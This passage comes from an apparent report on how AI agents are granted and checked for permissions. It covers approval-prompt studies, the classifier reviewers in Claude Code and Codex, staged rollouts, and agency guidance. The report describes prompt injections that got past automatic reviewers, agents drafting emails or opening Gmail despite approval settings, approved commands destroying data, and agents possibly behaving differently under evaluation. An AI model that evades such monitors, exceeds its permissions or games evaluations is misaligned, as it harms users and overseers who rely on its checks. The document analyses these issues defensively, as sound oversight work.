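| Read private messages | 35.3 | 43.2 | 73.9 |
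| All seven | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already decided the action, and those who chose "never" were probably the most cautious. Leaving them out can't explain the whole difference, because even when everyone is counted, 60.4% of the unrequested actions in this group went through, compared with 40.3% under manual approval. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the real dangers, but Yan didn't ask why they approved.

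An agent that offers to call the airport and gets a yes has been authorized to call it, and some people may have been glad of the offer, so these approvals were not necessarily mistakes. But some contradicted what participants had said they wanted when they judged examples of the same kinds of action before the simulated day. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an action that later came up as a prompt, and in 24 of those they approved it.

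Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", although that rule would have blocked every unrequested look at bank records and messages without hindering the assigned task. Participants couldn't have known in advance that the task required no private information.

In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. If the software had instead blocked every action the model sent, none of the unrequested ones would have gone through, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 actions that the task required. Auto mode takes this approach, refusing the action and letting the agent look for another way. This keeps people from approving unrequested actions, but the agent has to be able to recover when a required action is refused.

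Rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but after counting the time spent writing the rules, the total saving was about 13 seconds, which could be due to chance. A user who keeps the same rules for months would save more. The study lasted about 11 minutes with nothing real at stake, and its four broad categories may have pushed people towards "ask". Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the results were similar among those originally assigned at random.

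People stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions in Yan's study than in Anthropic's tester study. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a long series of technical prompts. This suggests that companies can help human approvers catch more unwanted actions by sending them fewer, clearer prompts, though the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much this would help.

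### What current permission systems offer

Better rules might help where the four broad ones failed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, including Progent and MiniScope. Most aim for at least one of three things: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and deterministic enforcement, where the same action under the same rules always gets the same decision. Twelve of the systems are designed to need little effort. Five of those enforce their rules deterministically and two express them formally, but none does both.

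A user who lets an agent read a folder in March may not want it to read that folder in June, but only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two of those six allow it only between sessions.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. These offered either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. When they set a permission to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, it still created an email draft without asking. The only way they found to prevent this was to remove the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode asked first.

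Cowork appeared to offer no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from an existing session. Codex was more open about its automatic reviewer, which was clearly labelled and off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

These observations were made from outside the companies, which may have changed the products since. But they point to a risk that accuracy figures don't measure. A user who believes an agent will ask before acting may give it access they would otherwise refuse.

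### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and requests the user's approval to act outside it. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers these requests. Auto-review resembles auto mode in most ways, but its reviewer is given more information.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | Routine actions that the sandbox allows |
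| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | The same |
| Returns to a person after | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Who reviews by default | The classifier | The user |

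OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the reviewer can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In principle, it could check who owns a job before letting Codex cancel it. But these lookups also expose the reviewer to outside text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

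In an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Codex carried out 9,280 in the sandbox and requested approval for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Codex therefore interrupted users three times instead of 720, which fits OpenAI's estimate of about 200 times fewer interruptions.

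Most of this gain depends on the sandbox, which handled nearly 93% of the actions without anyone's approval. If more of an agent's work happens outside the sandbox, as with the office assistant's refunds and emails, the reviewer has to decide many more cases, and its errors matter more.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how Auto-review handles harmless requests by checking whether it agreed with users, and it accepted 99.1% of the requests they had approved. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of those requests may have been harmful if OpenAI's staff approve things as readily as Claude Code's users do. Auto-review also refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but Anthropic tested it on real cases, which may have been harder to recognise.

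The only direct comparison is the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. No attack on the Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without the classifier. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the test is good evidence about the models but reveals little about auto mode's classifier. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

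### Matching the approver to the action

The earlier office assistant example assumed that an employee who spends 20 seconds on each email catches nine bad ones in ten. The employee has to catch at least 83% for the check to pay for itself. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the check costs about 17 cents per email and saves less than three. For a mailing to the whole customer list, where the expected loss is $20, a minute of checking costs 50 cents and saves $2.72 even at that rate. Spotting dangerous commands is different from spotting bad emails, so these figures are only a guide, but they are a reason to reserve human approval for a few large decisions. An employee with three prompts a day is also likely to read them more carefully than one with 100.

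Anthropic gives similar advice. In March it described auto mode as a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic chose, work in much the same way. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews anything Claude Code writes to colleagues before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Nuro's engineers also use written rules to forbid the most dangerous commands outright, so that blocking them never depends on anyone's judgement.

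The mail-order company could combine all of these for refunds. A written rule would cap each refund at 60 euros, a classifier would check that the complaint supports the refund, and the employee would approve one list of the day's refunds instead of 30 separate prompts. This would make the decision more like reviewing a plan, which Claude Code's users seem to take more seriously. The list would have to include the reason for each refund so that the employee could check whether it was justified.

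An approver may need to see what an action does as well as what the agent typed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed a command the user had requested, and the command also destroyed data. One was supposed to copy a project to a test directory but also overwrote the project's source code. The other was supposed to update a database but also deleted three tables. A careful person would probably have approved both commands too, because the user had asked for exactly those commands. The test used another company's model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic runs it.

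The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of its effects. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver refused. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the update the user needed. A typical report is under one kilobyte, and approval takes about three seconds, no longer than without a report. This works for files and databases that the harness can copy. A trial run can't show how a customer will react to an email or whether a refund is deserved, so an approver still has to judge those from the request and the evidence behind it.

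## Widening access as evidence accumulates

The loss formula requires an error rate, and a company that has just installed an agent doesn't have one. It can estimate the rate by giving the agent little access at first and adding more as its record grows. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partners in May 2026, recommends this kind of phased deployment and reducing access after failures. The guidance doesn't specify how many successes or failures should trigger a change, but a company can work that out from its own costs.

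### Four stages

For the mail-order company's office assistant, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed first | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up orders and summarise complaints | A check that its tools can't change or send anything | It reads records the task didn't need |
| Propose | Draft emails, refunds and deletions for an employee to carry out | 300 checked summaries with no serious error | A draft follows an instruction planted in a complaint |
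| Make reversible changes | Delete records that the harness has copied | 1,800 proposed deletions with no error, and 59 successful test restores | A restore fails, or someone notices a mistake too late to undo it |
| Take limited irreversible actions | Email the address on an order | 1,200 drafts with no harmful error | Errors exceed the break-even rate, or an action gets past a limit |

The proposal stage produces the most useful evidence, because the agent has to choose an action, but a mistake wastes only the time it takes to read the draft. At 17 cents per check, 1,200 drafts cost the company about $200.

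Each kind of action has to go through the stages separately, since a good record of sending emails is weak evidence that an agent will handle deletions well. Some actions skip a stage because they have no reversible version. Sending an email is one example, although a queue that holds the message for ten minutes comes close.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, distinguishes what an agent can do from how much it decides without a person. It describes four levels of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person only auditing the results afterwards. A company can expand the agent's abilities or its independence, and it seems wise to change one at a time. If the company gives the assistant a new tool and drops the approval prompts in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in errors.

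### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs, the company can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. By the exact formula, the ten good jobs in the stock-options case were only enough to rule out failure rates above 26%.

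The break-even error rates from the earlier examples determine how much evidence each permission needs. The last column assumes 100 emails and 20 proposed deletions a day, and one mailing a week.

| Action | Break-even error rate | Clean runs needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send one email | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 12 days |
| Delete a record, with a snapshot that works 95% of the time | 1 in 595 | 1,800 | 3 months |
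| Delete a record, with no way to restore it | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| Email the whole customer list | 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million | 23,000 years |

The snapshot cuts the evidence needed for deletions by a factor of about 17, because the company can tolerate more errors when it can repair most of them. The expected loss alone doesn't show this advantage of reversibility. The company also has to test the snapshots, but 59 successful restores in a row are enough to rule out a success rate below 95%. No realistic record would be long enough to justify letting the agent email the whole list without approval, so a person has to keep approving those mailings or the company has to send each one to fewer people.

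A company can relax the 95% confidence standard for minor mistakes. At 80% confidence, about 640 error-free emails would be enough instead of 1,200.

One failure doesn't have to end a trial. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs if one of them fails and about 63,000 if two do. But the company shouldn't restart the count after each failure and grant access after 30,000 runs in a row without one. An agent that really fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing that test on each attempt, so it will eventually pass if the count keeps restarting.

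### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that runs are independent, which they often aren't. If misreading a template can spoil a whole day's emails, as in an earlier example, 30,000 good emails sent over 300 days count as only 300 trials for that kind of error. The company can then rule out a rate above one bad day in 100, but not a lower rate.

A clean record can include failures that nobody noticed. If reviewers notice a fraction d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(n × d). An employee who catches nine bad drafts in ten would have to read about 1,330 drafts without finding a bad one, instead of 1,200. If the employee caught only 13.6% of bad drafts, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the number would rise to about 8,800.

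A model update makes the old record much less useful, because a new model may be better on average and still fail at something its predecessor handled. The careful response is to return to the proposal stage. An option that takes less work is to replay old requests through the new model with its tools disconnected and have an employee review only the cases where it proposes something different from the old model. A new prompt or tool can matter as much as a new model, and IMDA recommends formal change management because small changes can have outsized effects.

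New tasks cause a similar problem. Summer Yue's agent behaved well on a small test inbox but not on her much larger main one, which was in effect a new task.

A clean record is least reliable as evidence of safety when someone is attacking the agent. If one email in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, an agent that has handled 30,000 emails without incident has faced only about 30 attacks, which is enough to rule out an attack success rate above roughly 10%. Once attackers find a wording that works, they can send it as often as they like, so the past rate of incidents does not predict the next week's.

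Counting clean runs can't solve this when the possible loss is large. In the earlier example, leaking the customer database cost the company $1 million, and each email earned it 30 cents after subtracting the cost of ordinary errors. The company gains overall only if leaks happen less than once in 3.3 million emails. Establishing that would take 10 million emails without a leak, or about 270 years at 100 a day. The company needs a limit outside the model, such as a database tool that returns one order at a time.

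Clean test results are even weaker evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation, which is a reason to prefer a record of ordinary work.

### When to withdraw access

Withdrawing access after any mistake would be too strict for emails. An assistant that sends 100 emails a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong will send a bad one about every ten days, but the permission is still worth having at that error rate. The company could instead withdraw access after four bad emails in a block of 1,200. This assistant would then lose its access in about 3% of blocks, while one with an error rate of 1 in 200, twice the break-even rate, would lose it in about 85%.

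For actions that can do severe harm, the company can't wait for a fourth failure and should treat a near-miss as the trigger instead. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the harness blocked the office assistant's attempt to email the customer list, that would count. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but the three US agencies say they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

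One recommendation is to have mechanisms that can quickly block or shut down an agent, and to check that it is contained before letting it resume. Speed matters because the deletions in the stock-options case reportedly took less than two minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

### How much access people grant in practice

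The largest published study of these choices is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). In the first of its two parts, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Claude labelled each call based on its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

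That 0.8% is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as irreversible in their registry. The definitions differ, but agents probably also use irreversible tools much less often than harmless ones. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The actual chance almost certainly varies with the kind of work, since an agent that answers customers will send far more emails than one that edits code, and software engineering made up nearly half of all the calls.

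Claude also scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Most groups were low-risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

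People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% of those on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also take on more of the complex tasks.

The other part of the study followed users of Claude Code, where Anthropic could see whole sessions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with monitoring, and step in when something goes wrong.

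The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. Others happened because the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Monitoring also works best for reversible actions, since interrupting an agent after it has sent an email doesn't unsend it.

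Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

### Limits of the usage figures

The labels are Claude's judgements. Anthropic compared some of them with internal data, but for privacy reasons it couldn't inspect the underlying conversations by hand. It found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats the figures for involvement as upper limits. Claude may also have missed some involvement, because customers may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

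Single calls can't show how several steps that are harmless on their own cause harm together. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and all the sampled calls come from one provider.

The change with experience may partly reflect which users stay. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been willing to grant more freedom from the start. The figures also date from before Anthropic made auto mode the default, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably much higher now.

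Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, asking among other things whether people without coding experience can direct an agent. It doesn't appear to have updated the tool-call figures.

### Whether users grant too little or too much

Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in these results, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were catching up with what the models could already do. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that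 Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate.

The May guidance from six agencies starts from the opposite concern. The agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA and the NSA in the US. They tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices, evaluations and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

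Agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including vulnerability to prompt injection, and each added tool or data source gives attackers another way in. Security is nearly impossible to validate reliably because the results of existing evaluations can change with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains that access and approves payments that look legitimate in the logs.

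The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions that have high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Anthropic agrees that people must be able to intervene, but opposes rules that require approval of every action, which create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The May guidance doesn't ask for that either, so the two are closer on approvals than on what agents should be doing.

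Their evidence also comes from different settings. Anthropic's best data concern programming, where users can test the output and undo most changes. The agencies write for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where an attack can do lasting damage. Their incentives differ too. Anthropic earns more when people delegate more, while a security agency gets blamed for a breach and gets little credit for the work an agent saves.

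The overhang seems real for reversible programming work, but it is a weak argument for wider access to anything irreversible, because neither the length of a turn nor a 50% success rate measures how often an agent does serious harm. Anthropic cautions that METR's five hours and its own turn lengths aren't directly comparable. Many failed tasks are harmless, but the office assistant's email permission requires a harmful error rate below 1 in 400, and these figures can't show whether an agent meets that requirement.

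Read literally, though, the agencies' limit would rule out most of the office assistant's job, since customer records are sensitive and refunds move money. The guidance also isn't quite consistent, because it restricts agents to low-risk tasks yet recommends that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work would never propose. A company could reasonably start with this limit and require evidence before each expansion of the agent's access.

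### Later guidance from the United States and Singapore

Official advice on setting an agent's access is still incomplete. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* gave a partial answer based on the replies. It recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. It also warns of approval fatigue, and that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets while trying different routes to a goal.

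More detailed controls are on the way. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed separate sets for single agents and groups of agents in October, but both were still only proposals. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies must now use for AI, under an executive order of 29 September.)

Singapore's IMDA gives reversibility a more explicit role, listing it among the factors that determine risk, along with the range of an agent's actions and its autonomy. It also separates permission to read from permission to write. It recommends human approval at checkpoints such as irreversible actions, and a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. A company should track how often approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, to check that they are still paying attention. For example, an employee who approves 100 emails in two minutes and rejects none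 is probably not reading them.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the government released a starter kit on 14 October that checks which tools an agent used and what data it accessed. A company could use such checks at the read-only stage, when the main question is whether the agent opens records it doesn't need. The government's frameworks may soon change, because it is reviewing them to account for more autonomous agents, according to *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (CNA, 2026).
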